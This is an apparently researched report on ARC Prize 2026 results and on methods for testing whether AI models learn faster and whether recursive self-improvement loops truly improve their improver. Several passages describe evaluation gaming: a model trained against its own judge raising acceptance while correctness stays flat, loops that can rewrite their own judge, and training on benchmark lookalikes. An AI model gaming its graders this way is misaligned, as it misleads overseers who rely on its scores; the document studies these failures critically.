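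ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The previous year's winner had solved 24.03%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize, and shared a bonus pool of $150,000. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

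GPT-6.2's 95.8% is only a few points higher, though the two figures come from different sets of 120 puzzles. An open system on a small budget had almost matched the best commercial models on this test, about a year after the competition's best entry scored below Gemini 3 Pro.

Across its two tests, the competition attracted 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, compared with 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025. With that many entries, some could move up a leaderboard by luck. According to ARC Prize, the rules guard against this by requiring teams to publish their solutions before they receive an official private score, so nobody could use that score to choose between versions. But teams knew the format and had been able to prepare for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles since March 2025.

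One entry was a model with 76 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than Qwen3.8-27B, and it was trained from scratch, so it had little general knowledge to draw on. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above the previous year's winning score on the private puzzles. Small size limits how much a model can bring to a puzzle from its training, but it does not show how many practice puzzles the model needed to reach that score.

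Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. Tufa Labs had also won the first of the two milestone prizes in June with a system called The Duck, which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open language model that plays by writing code. The Duck turns the board into Python variables, reasons about them, runs some code, makes a move and checks the result, then repeats. Tufa Labs' December score is close to the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached under the Standard harness. The comparison is loose because the competition uses separate games and lets entrants design their own harness, whereas the Standard harness gives a model only its notes.

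Alexis Fox and co-authors, who also worked on the harness, won the first prize for a paper. They record everything a model sees and does in a game, and let the model search that record with code. The organisers awarded nearly $1 million of the $2 million on offer, including about $450,000 to Chen for his scores and papers. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### How ARC Prize reads the results

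ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra is one. In March it warned that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was an AGI. In September it called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Much of the real world is less orderly, and people often have to decide what counts as success.

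Faisal reports that in December the organisers concluded from the year that leading AI systems can now work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally. Their examples were OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. They think these proofs and the games draw on the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration. If they are right, ARC-AGI-3 measured something useful outside the test, which is the evidence Valiant had asked for about learning efficiency. So far, the only support is that the two lists of abilities look similar. A stronger case would need game scores that predicted which models went on to solve open problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some open problems when it scored 7.78%.

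ARC Prize is working on ways to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation but has not published a method for either. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, concerns what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and producing new ones. They plan to release it in the first quarter of 2027.

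## Whether higher ARC scores show faster learning

GPT-6 Astra finished ARC-AGI-3 levels in about half the moves that people needed. A model can save moves by learning a game's rules from less evidence, which is the ability the score is meant to measure. It can also save moves without learning any faster if it practised on similar games in training, has better software around it, or calculates far more between moves. On the grid puzzles, a model can also raise its score by getting the right answer from a rule that the designer never intended.

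### Training on lookalike tasks

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes a cheap way for a laboratory to prepare a model for ARC puzzles. The laboratory asks a model to write new puzzles in the same format, has it attempt them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Suppose the model solves 5% of a million generated puzzles in the first round, which gives 50,000 worked solutions to train on. If the training raises its success rate to 15%, the next million puzzles give 150,000. After enough rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any the designers might invent, so it has little left to work out during the test.

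This self-improving loop works like the first of the two invented laboratories, which wrote practice puzzles for its system. Such puzzles are not hard to generate. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that assembles each puzzle from a layout (a hollow rectangle among single cells, say), a selector (the objects inside the rectangle) and an action (paint them green). Replacing the selector with "objects above the rectangle" gives a different puzzle. Each puzzle is a program, so it supplies its own correct answers. When the researchers checked 1,600 puzzles by hand, only 6.2% needed repair. They built the generator for testing models, but some ARC competitors have openly used similar methods for training. The team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. SOAR, a system whose paper won second prize that year, trains a language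 model on records of its own searches for solutions.

The best-known evidence that commercial models have also practised is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. Models receive ARC grids as digits, and ARC's own display shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The colour code must have been in its training data. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model, but they cannot tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the score. The puzzles and their colour code have been on the web since 2019, so a model could have learned the colours without having practised on any generated puzzles.

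In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with other symbols. The digits are arbitrary labels, so replacing them should not affect a solver that has worked out a rule about shapes. GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower with the symbols on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in each of two runs. The researchers infer that training on ARC had fitted the model to the usual notation, though some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of reading an unfamiliar one.

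Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles public since 2023, and on 1,600 new puzzles. Each ConceptARC puzzle is built on one of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside", and the new puzzles use the same ideas. The models averaged 54.4% on ConceptARC but only 31.2% on the new puzzles. Having seen the old puzzles in training would explain the drop, but so would the new puzzles being harder. For example, the original set shows a count as a separate bar, while the new one lays coloured stripes over the grid. The models also ranked in a similar order on both sets, which would be surprising if some had practised on the old puzzles much more than others.

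Training on synthetic lookalike games helps less with ARC-AGI-3, because its private games share few mechanics with the 25 public ones. But the technical report still lists such training as a form of overfitting, and no one can tell from a score whether a company has done it. Thousands of generated games could teach a model to try every key once, or to watch for a counter that runs down. Deciding whether those habits are contamination or better learning raises the same difficulty as inherited priors do.

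### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

Chollet and colleagues make the broader claim that AI reasoning works reliably only where the training data cover a field well and a program can check the answers exactly. They think human reasoning doesn't depend on these conditions. If they are right, a rise in ARC scores mainly shows that companies' training data now cover ARC.

Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, argues along the same lines in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, models that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 scored much lower on it, although the format was the same. He thinks a general ability to infer rules would have carried over. He adds that base models stayed in single digits on ARC-AGI-2 while reasoning models improved, so the gain came from the later stage of training, where a company can add as many practice puzzles as it likes. His first argument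 is weaker, because people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so any solver of limited ability would have scored lower.

The claim about knowledge is also hard to test, because its defenders can explain any success afterwards by saying that the model's training covered the task. According to the technical report from April 2026, even the latest reasoning models had limited ability to cover new domains. By September, Astra had finished almost all of 55 private games. Either the claim was too strong, or the training of today's models covers abstract games in general. The second explanation is consistent with the claim, but the claim then has little content unless someone can say in advance what a model's training does not cover.

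More knowledge does not always mean fewer moves, either. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that both kept mistaking new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game about transforming a symbol, as the brick-breaking game Breakout and spent its moves testing that wrong idea.

### What the harness adds

OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on two faults in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out its plan again at every move, and in long conversations it did so without the earliest part of the record.

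When OpenAI turned on the two settings that correct these faults, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. It estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

The model needed fewer moves to learn a game because it stopped forgetting what it had worked out, though no ability was added to its weights. Neither setting is specific to ARC, and OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept, so the higher score is probably the fairer measure of how fast Sol learns.

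The Duke harness is a different case, because its builders designed it with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. ARC Prize hired researchers to write general harnesses while showing them only three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35 it scored 0% both ways. TR87 was not one of the three games, so the harness helped with at least one game its builders had not worked from, although ARC Prize concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. ARC Prize also released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean.

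NVIDIA (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 using Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a harness it had built for another purpose. AVO had previously spent seven days speeding up a piece of code for graphics chips, exploring more than 500 ideas and keeping 40 versions. It stores what it has learned outside the model's working memory, and a supervising process steps in when the main agent gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 moves and scored 100%.

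The post's headline compares this with a baseline of 30%, although the text warns against treating the difference as AVO's contribution. The baseline, 30.16% before rounding, comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested the model at a different reasoning setting. ARC Prize's official scores also come from the semi-private games, while AVO played only the public ones. VISTA, another harness that used Opus 5, is a closer comparison. It completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 moves, and AVO needed about 12% fewer. But NVIDIA points out that the two harnesses differ in memory, in how they show the board to the model and in other ways.

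The same model reached the last level of every public game with two different harnesses, but Duke's harness did not help an earlier Claude model on BP35. This suggests that a harness mostly determines whether a capable model keeps what it learns, and can do little for a model that fails to learn.

ARC Prize counts a harness as part of the model if it sits behind the company's public interface, though others could draw the boundary elsewhere. Techniques can cross that boundary over time. Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a technique that DeepMind researchers applied to GPT-3 from outside, and it counted as human help until OpenAI built it into its o1 model a few years later.

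For a self-improving loop, a more useful boundary includes whatever the loop can change and keep. A loop that writes its own memory tool has improved its own learning speed. If NVIDIA's engineers supply the tool, the finished agent learns just as fast, but the engineers made the improvement.

### Thinking that costs no moves

ARC-AGI-3 does not count reasoning as a move, so a newer model might need fewer moves only because it thinks longer before each one. Extra thinking explains part of some high scores on the grid puzzles, including the o3 preview's.

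On the games, most of the evidence suggests that longer calculation is not the main reason for higher scores. Sol nearly tripled its score while writing far less. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra with its maker's memory features, setting reasoning effort to none lowered the score by only about three points. Astra probably still did some reasoning in these runs, because that setting may not stop a model from working things out in the notes it writes between moves. But if long calculation were the main source of Astra's short solutions, reducing it should have lowered the score by more than three points.

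The amount of computation behind a given score still varies widely. PRO-LONG, the harness in which Astra built its own tools, keeps the full history in a file outside the conversation and fetches only the parts it needs. According to research cited by Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as PRO-LONG, with similar scores.

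Chollet's formula leaves out computation, so a new model that uses fewer moves by computing more counts as a faster learner. By Sunehag's standard, the model has improved only if it also does better with the same amount of computation.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group also asked what models had learned when they solved a puzzle correctly. Beger, Yi and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test grids of ConceptARC and asked for both the answer and the rule in words. Team members judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

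In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant wrote that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples by coincidence but fails on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the rarest values and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

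With Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, against 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures while the models read numbers, so people could not have used shortcuts based on the numbers.

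A model that finds a rule fitting every example has learned something, but the rule may cover fewer cases than the score suggests. Testing each puzzle on more grids would show how far the rule extends, and Mondorf and colleagues used ten. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63.5% of the grids on average. If those successes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently learned some rules completely and others only in part. Careless errors in copying large grids may account for some of the failures.

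*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 drew 84% to 89% of the output grids correctly. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, drew 63% and 73% correctly. The models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

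Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses. A model that passes each use 90% of the time, independently, passes all five 59% of the time, which is about what the best model achieved. The lowest result corresponds to passing each use about 73% of the time. Luck also affects the results, as GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. More worryingly, models often contradicted their own rule even after writing it correctly as a program.

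On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the five models passed all five uses 1% to 8% of the time. The team guesses that these puzzles fall between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, so the result doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. The team has no human score for comparison, because it checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could draw the correct output.

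Models can also rely on unintended rules in the games. In ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. Because later levels build on earlier ones, a wrong theory usually fails eventually. Shortcuts are therefore a less likely explanation for Astra's nearly complete runs than for a correct answer on a grid puzzle with one test.

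### Small models trained from scratch

Other researchers instead test small networks that have not been trained on internet text, so the networks' scores cannot come from a language model's general knowledge.

CompressARC, the purest case, starts with 76,000 random weights, trains on a single puzzle, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, which is closely related to the program lengths in Chollet's formula. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and reworks its answer up to 16 times. Vakde objects that the usual count leaves out more than 100 million other weights, which store a separate entry for each puzzle and make the model "more like a lookup table". The model's training is also long for such a small network. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, puts it at about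 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, or 576 million presentations drawn from a small set of puzzles.

Vakde's model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. His *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier version with 28 million weights that cost about $2 to train and run. The later version took an hour and a half on one graphics card and cost 67 cents. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by the pseudonymous developer N8python, reports a transformer with 50 million weights. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat each grid as a picture and train a standard image network on it.

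| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus puzzle entries | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's first model | 28 million | 27.5% | |
| Vakde's second model | | 44% | 7% |
| N8python's transformer | 50 million | 47.75% | |
| Hu and colleagues' Vision ARC | | 60.4% | |

These scores count against the strictest version of the claim that reasoning depends on knowledge, since a network can solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 without broad training. N8python's figures show that much of this learning happens during the test. The 50-million-weight model solved 9% of the puzzles before further training on the test puzzles' own examples and 47.75% afterward. Allowing two guesses per puzzle and drawing 128 candidate answers from altered copies also raised the second score.

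But designers can still build strong priors into the structure of a network that has no general knowledge. When Vakde replaced an encoding that places each cell in three dimensions with an ordinary one-dimensional encoding, his score fell from 44% to 24%. It fell by the same amount when he removed the separate entry for each puzzle. When he trained on each puzzle alone, it fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC. More than half of his score therefore depended on learning from many puzzles at once, including the examples from the test puzzles. Critics call that unrealistic, and he partly agrees.

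The small systems also score far below the large models on ARC-AGI-2, where the leading models score above 90%. Knowledge, practice puzzles or a better way of learning could each explain that gap.

### What a fair comparison of two generations would need

To find out whether its new model learns faster than the previous one, a company would need to test both on tasks that neither could have practised on, with the same harness and computing budget. It should vary the number of examples or moves each model gets, and use enough test cases per task to catch a model that relies on an unintended rule. Recoding the colours would show whether either model depends on the usual notation.

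A newer model that needs three examples where the old one needed ten might simply know more, rather than learn faster. To find out which, the company would have to train both generations on the same data, changing only the method of learning, or retrain the new model without the puzzle-like material. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models, and leaderboards do not include such comparisons.

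The closest published comparison is a by-product of work by Mondorf and colleagues, who gave two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models the same 1,600 new puzzles, with the same prompt and three examples per puzzle. Qwen3-32B solved 10.5% of the test grids, and the later Qwen3.5-27B, which has fewer weights, solved 63.5%. A gap that wide on new puzzles is good evidence that the newer model infers more from three examples. But the experiment did not control what either model had seen in training, and the puzzles are of a familiar type, so heavy practice on generated puzzles could also explain the gap.

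The same study contains a rough learning curve. The researchers trained Vision ARC, a model with about 18 million weights, from scratch. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids, more than Qwen3-32B. With 24, it solved 77.4%, more than Qwen3.5-27B solved with three. Similar curves for two generations of a language model, trained on known and matching data, would show how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill.

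## How to test whether an improver has become better

Even a fair comparison of two generations measures only the systems, so it cannot show whether the loop's improver has become better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers make about self-improving loops and matches each with the experiment that would support it.

### The five claims

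Suppose a loop revises a coding agent for 20 rounds, and the agent's score rises from 40% to 70% on the tasks the loop uses to choose changes. Chen and colleagues call that score the development signal. An audit is a test that the loop does not use to choose changes.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final agent beats the one the loop started with. | An audit of both agents on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and a grader that does not share the errors of the loop's own judge |
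| Accumulating gains | The agent keeps getting better over the rounds. | An audit of each version the loop kept, always on the same tasks |
| Repeatable gains | The loop produces gains again when it runs again from the same start. | At least two complete runs, each with its own audit, and a report of how much they differ |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one. | A swap test |
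| Compounding | The improver's advantage itself grows over time. | A series of swap tests over a stated number of generations, with the total cost |

Researchers often offer only weak evidence that an improver has become better. Testing the finished agent 20 times shows how much its score varies between tests, but not whether a second run of the improvement loop would produce an equally good agent. An improver does not necessarily become better by editing its own code.

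A system can meet some of these claims without meeting the others. A loop whose improver never changes can meet the first three, and many useful systems work this way. A later improver can also beat an earlier one even if the agent's own scores rose and fell along the way. Researchers who claim only a better product need only the evidence for that claim.

### The swap test, step by step

To find out whether 20 rounds improved the improver, researchers could proceed as follows.

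1. They save the improver from before round 1 and the improver from after round 20, and freeze both so that neither changes during the test. Each keeps its own code, settings and memory.
2. They make ten identical copies of the original agent, which scored 40%. Two different agents that both score 40% will not do, because one may be easier to improve.
3. They set the same limits on proposals, computing power and tools for every run.
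4. The earlier improver works on five copies and the later improver on the other five, all in separate runs.
5. They audit all ten successors on held-out tasks.

| Improver | Successors' scores in the five runs | Average | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 46%, 49%, 44%, 51%, 50% | 48% | 8 points |
| Later | 53%, 50%, 56%, 52%, 54% | 53% | 13 points |

The improver gain is the difference between the two gains, which is 5 points. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, call this difference ΔG. In simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

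$$\Delta G = \mathrm{Avg}\left[(s_{\text{later}} - s_0) - (s_{\text{earlier}} - s_0)\right]$$

Here s₀ is the starting system's score on the held-out tasks. The other two scores are those of the successors that the later and the earlier improver produce from that system with the same budget. Avg is the average over starting systems, task groups and repeated runs.

The scores within each row vary by several points, so the estimated difference is rough, with a standard 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. With fewer runs or a smaller difference, the test may be inconclusive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used three runs per improver, which left the result inconclusive.

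Han and colleagues warn that ΔG can be positive even when both improvers do harm. If the earlier one lowers the agent's score from 40% to 35% and the later one lowers it only to 38%, ΔG is 3 points. They also recommend trying several starting systems. If both improvers add 4 points to the agent that scored 70%, the later improver's advantage applies to weak agents but not to strong ones. An improver may also work well only with the agent that developed alongside it.

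Improvers learn from experience, such as records of an agent's failures. Researchers can give both improvers the same records to test how well each uses them, or let each improver collect its own within the same limits. An improver that has only become better at choosing informative experiments would show no advantage in the first test but could show a large one in the second.

In Sunehag's recursive gain, each generation has to improve on itself. A swap test instead gives both improvers the same system to work on, so neither benefits from an easier starting point.

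A swap test does not show where a better improver came from. An improver that an engineer rewrote between rounds would also pass, so researchers also need records of what the system itself changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* sets a stricter condition for loops that revise their own improver. The improver revises itself once with everything it learned from earlier repairs and once without that knowledge. The revision made with the knowledge must beat both the one made without it and the old improver. Suppose the old improver's successors average 53%. If the revision made with the knowledge produces successors that average 58%, and the one made without it 54%, the knowledge helped the improver to improve itself. If both revisions produce successors that average 54%, the knowledge did not help.

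### Why beating a frozen loop is not enough

A more common experiment is to run the whole loop twice from the same agent, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver held fixed. Suppose that after 20 rounds the loop with the changing improver reaches 70% and the one with the fixed improver reaches 60%. With enough runs, the ten-point gap would fairly measure the benefit of letting the improver change over those rounds. But it would not show that the improver from round 20 is better than the original.

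After the first few rounds, the two improvers are working on different agents. Suppose the evolving improver edits itself in round 2 and, because of that edit, gives its agent a tool for running code. An agent with that tool would be easier for any improver to improve, so the gains would be larger from then on. The evolving loop would still finish ahead even if the improver's later edits to itself were all useless or harmful. The experiment can also miss a real improvement in the improver. If no agent can score above 75% on the benchmark, both loops will end up close to that limit, however much better one improver has become.

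### Why a better product is weak evidence about the process

Chen and colleagues prove three propositions about how a rising score can be misleading. For the simplest, they imagine a loop that tests the original agent and then 99 proposals, none of which is any better. Each score contains random error, and the loop accepts a proposal whenever its score is the highest so far. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. These chances, down to 1 in 100 for the last proposal, add up to 4.2, so the loop accepts about four useless changes on average. If it tries 1,000 proposals, it accepts about 6.5.

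When the errors follow a bell curve, the expected rise after 99 proposals is about 2.5 times the typical error of one score. This accounts for the false gain of about twelve points in the earlier example of 100 useless changes. The log would show a steady series of improvements, although the average gain in a fair audit is zero.

Real loops test every proposal on the same tasks, so the errors in their scores are partly shared, and the false gain may be smaller. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. The false gain still appeared in a project called Athanor, where researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates and found that 19 had scored higher on the first evaluation than on the average of the later ones. Researchers can measure the false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, which shows how much gain luck alone would produce.

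Testing an agent on new tasks can still overstate its improvement if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge in the self-improvement loop. Suppose the judge is a language model that overrates long answers. The agent learns to write longer answers, and by the end the judge overrates it by 12 points more than at the start. If the auditor is another model with half the same bias, the audited gain is 6 points too high, even if every task in the audit is new. In general, the error equals the growth in the judge's bias multiplied by the fraction of that bias the auditor shares.

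Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other companies' model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so auditing with a different model may not catch the errors. Running the code, checking against known answers or using a panel of experts is safer, because these graders are less likely to share the judge's bias. The problem gets worse if a loop rewrites its own judge, because scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale.

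The third proposition explains why more data from an ordinary run cannot replace a swap test. In a grid with a row for each round's agent and a column for each round's improver, an ordinary run fills in only the diagonal, because it tests the round 5 improver only on the round 5 agent, the round 6 improver only on the round 6 agent, and so on. Chen and colleagues show that if each agent is always paired with the same improver, the data would be exactly the same in a world where the choice of improver made no difference, so running the loop a hundred more times adds no evidence about whether that choice matters.

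In one example, two agents, A and B, both score zero. Any improver adds 10 points to A and 80 to B. If researchers see the earlier improver work on A and the later one on B, the later one looks 70 points better, although the two are equally good. An improver can also look worse while it is getting better, because gains usually shrink as an agent approaches a perfect score.

The proof assumes that researchers can separate the improver from the agent and that each agent is paired with only one improver. Some loops break the second condition by chance, for example when random choices pair the same agent with different improvers, and those pairs provide some information. When one model is both improver and agent, researchers can still run a swap test by having each generation try to improve copies of the same older model.

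### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues then checked how often researchers supply this evidence. On 17 October 2026 they searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173. After excluding surveys, theory, position papers and benchmarks that came with no improving system, they had 114 studies that had run a loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of them, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

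| What the researchers report | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 | 37% |
| Audits of two or more runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| A control with feedback removed or shuffled, or a similar check | 17 of 90 | 19% |
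| Audits across rounds, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| A swap test at a matched budget, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 | 15% |

Cost probably explains why so few researchers repeat the whole loop, since a single run may involve training models or thousands of agent sessions. It explains the shortage of swap tests less well, because 23 of the 26 studies that claim a better improver already paid for a related comparison. The researchers' own method came out ahead in 22 of those 23, but most of the comparisons tested something else. Seven compared an evolving loop with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the judge instead of the improver. Three ran both improvers from the same start but did not state that the budgets matched. Four met the full standard, including MetaRSI, whose updated improver added 7.2 points,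 compared with 4.9 for the original.

In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results show development gains that shrank, vanished or reversed in an audit. The real number could be higher, because 64 of the other 90 studies do not report scores in a way that would reveal this.

The counts are approximate. An AI assistant read every study and proposed the first codes, and a person who had not seen those codes coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed 177 times. A third reader, who did not know which codes came from the person, sided with the person in 174 of those cases. The team then corrected the sample and revised its rules, and an independent coder went through all the improver comparisons. Nobody individually checked the remaining codes.

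The errors seem to make the field look better than it is. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in the corrected sample, 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% audited reruns, compared with 22%. The 15% figure for swap tests is more reliable because it comes from the independent coding, but it is based on only 26 studies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

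Chen and colleagues may also have missed relevant tests and papers, because researchers may have run tests they did not report and many work on self-improving systems without using that phrase. To check how much the missing phrase mattered, the team coded 20 well-known works, 18 of them from outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only one included a swap test that met the standard.

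### Adding learning efficiency to the swap test

A swap test does not require new kinds of task. An improver that has become better at writing practice problems would pass, and it is a better improver for that purpose. But its successors might learn unfamiliar tasks no faster, as in the first of the two invented laboratories. Chen and colleagues coded whether researchers kept the test tasks out of selection, but not how much those tasks differed from the ones the loop practised on.

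Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, measure how efficiently agents learn from experience. They keep a model's weights fixed and let it play games such as chess, Go and Hex. Between rounds the model studies its games and writes tools and notes for later ones, and the researchers test it on games it has not learned from. Average plasticity is the gain in that test score divided by the cost of learning:

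$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

Learning efficiency at checkpoint T is (S_T − S₀) / C_T, where S₀ is the starting score, S_T is the score at T, and C_T is the money spent on learning by then, including failed attempts to revise the notes. This ratio falls if an agent keeps spending after its score has levelled off. For their main comparison, the researchers therefore fit a curve to the scores and count only the learning up to the point where the curve has made 90% of its rise. On that measure GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable reached the highest score.

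Plasticity cannot replace a swap test because each model improves only its own play, which is the same diagonal problem. Sol began Hard chess at nearly 0% and Fable at 37.5%, so they had different amounts of room to improve. Plasticity also depends on prices, and language models' training data includes a great deal about chess. Sol's score fell in NetHack, a long dungeon game.

Choosing the test tasks is harder than measuring the resources an improver uses. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) counts a gain as self-improvement only to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulty levels and tasks that the agent did not encounter while improving. The benchmark's software generates the held-out tasks first and then rejects any practice task that duplicates one. The held-out tasks may still closely resemble the practice tasks because they come from the same generator.

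To test for both kinds of improvement, researchers could keep the swap test and audit its successors twice, first on held-out tasks of the familiar kind and then on unfamiliar tasks. In the second audit, they would count how many examples each successor needs to reach a fixed score. Outside designers should write the unfamiliar tasks after the researchers have frozen the improvers and their successors. Otherwise the improver, which counts as a developer under Chollet's stricter standard, could have prepared for them.

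Suppose the original agent solves 40% of familiar tasks and needs 60 examples to learn an unfamiliar one. The test could have several outcomes.

| System | Score on familiar tasks | Examples needed on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40% | 60 |
| Earlier improver's successors | 48% | 58 |
| Later improver's successors, case A | 53% | 58 |
| Later improver's successors, case B | 53% | 30 |
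| Later improver's successors, case C | 48% | 30 |

In case A, the later improver is better, but only at adding skill of the familiar kind. In case B, it also produces faster learners. An ordinary swap test would count case C as a failure, although by Chollet's standard the later improver has made more progress there than in case A.

Researchers should use a fresh copy of each successor for every unfamiliar task, so that nothing carries over between tasks, and give every successor the same harness and computing limit. They should test each copy after, say, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, because one system can learn faster at first and another later. Han and colleagues similarly point out that the final score on a fixed budget, the area under a learning curve and the budget needed to reach a threshold measure different things, so a system can win on one and lose on another.

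If the later improver's successors learn faster, removing their stored notes and repeating the second audit would show how much of the advantage came from stored knowledge. This would help predict whether the gain will last on even more distant tasks.

The improver's own ability to learn needs a separate test. Researchers could give the earlier and later improvers a kind of system that neither has worked on, such as a robot's controller if the previous 20 rounds were spent on coding agents, and count the trials each needs to raise the system's performance to a set level. If the earlier improver needs 200 trials and the later one 80, the later one has become better at improving unfamiliar systems. This test would give better evidence than the others of how long a loop can keep going as its research problems change. Once anybody uses the results to revise the improver, that kind of system is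 no longer unfamiliar, so every later generation needs to be tested on a new one.

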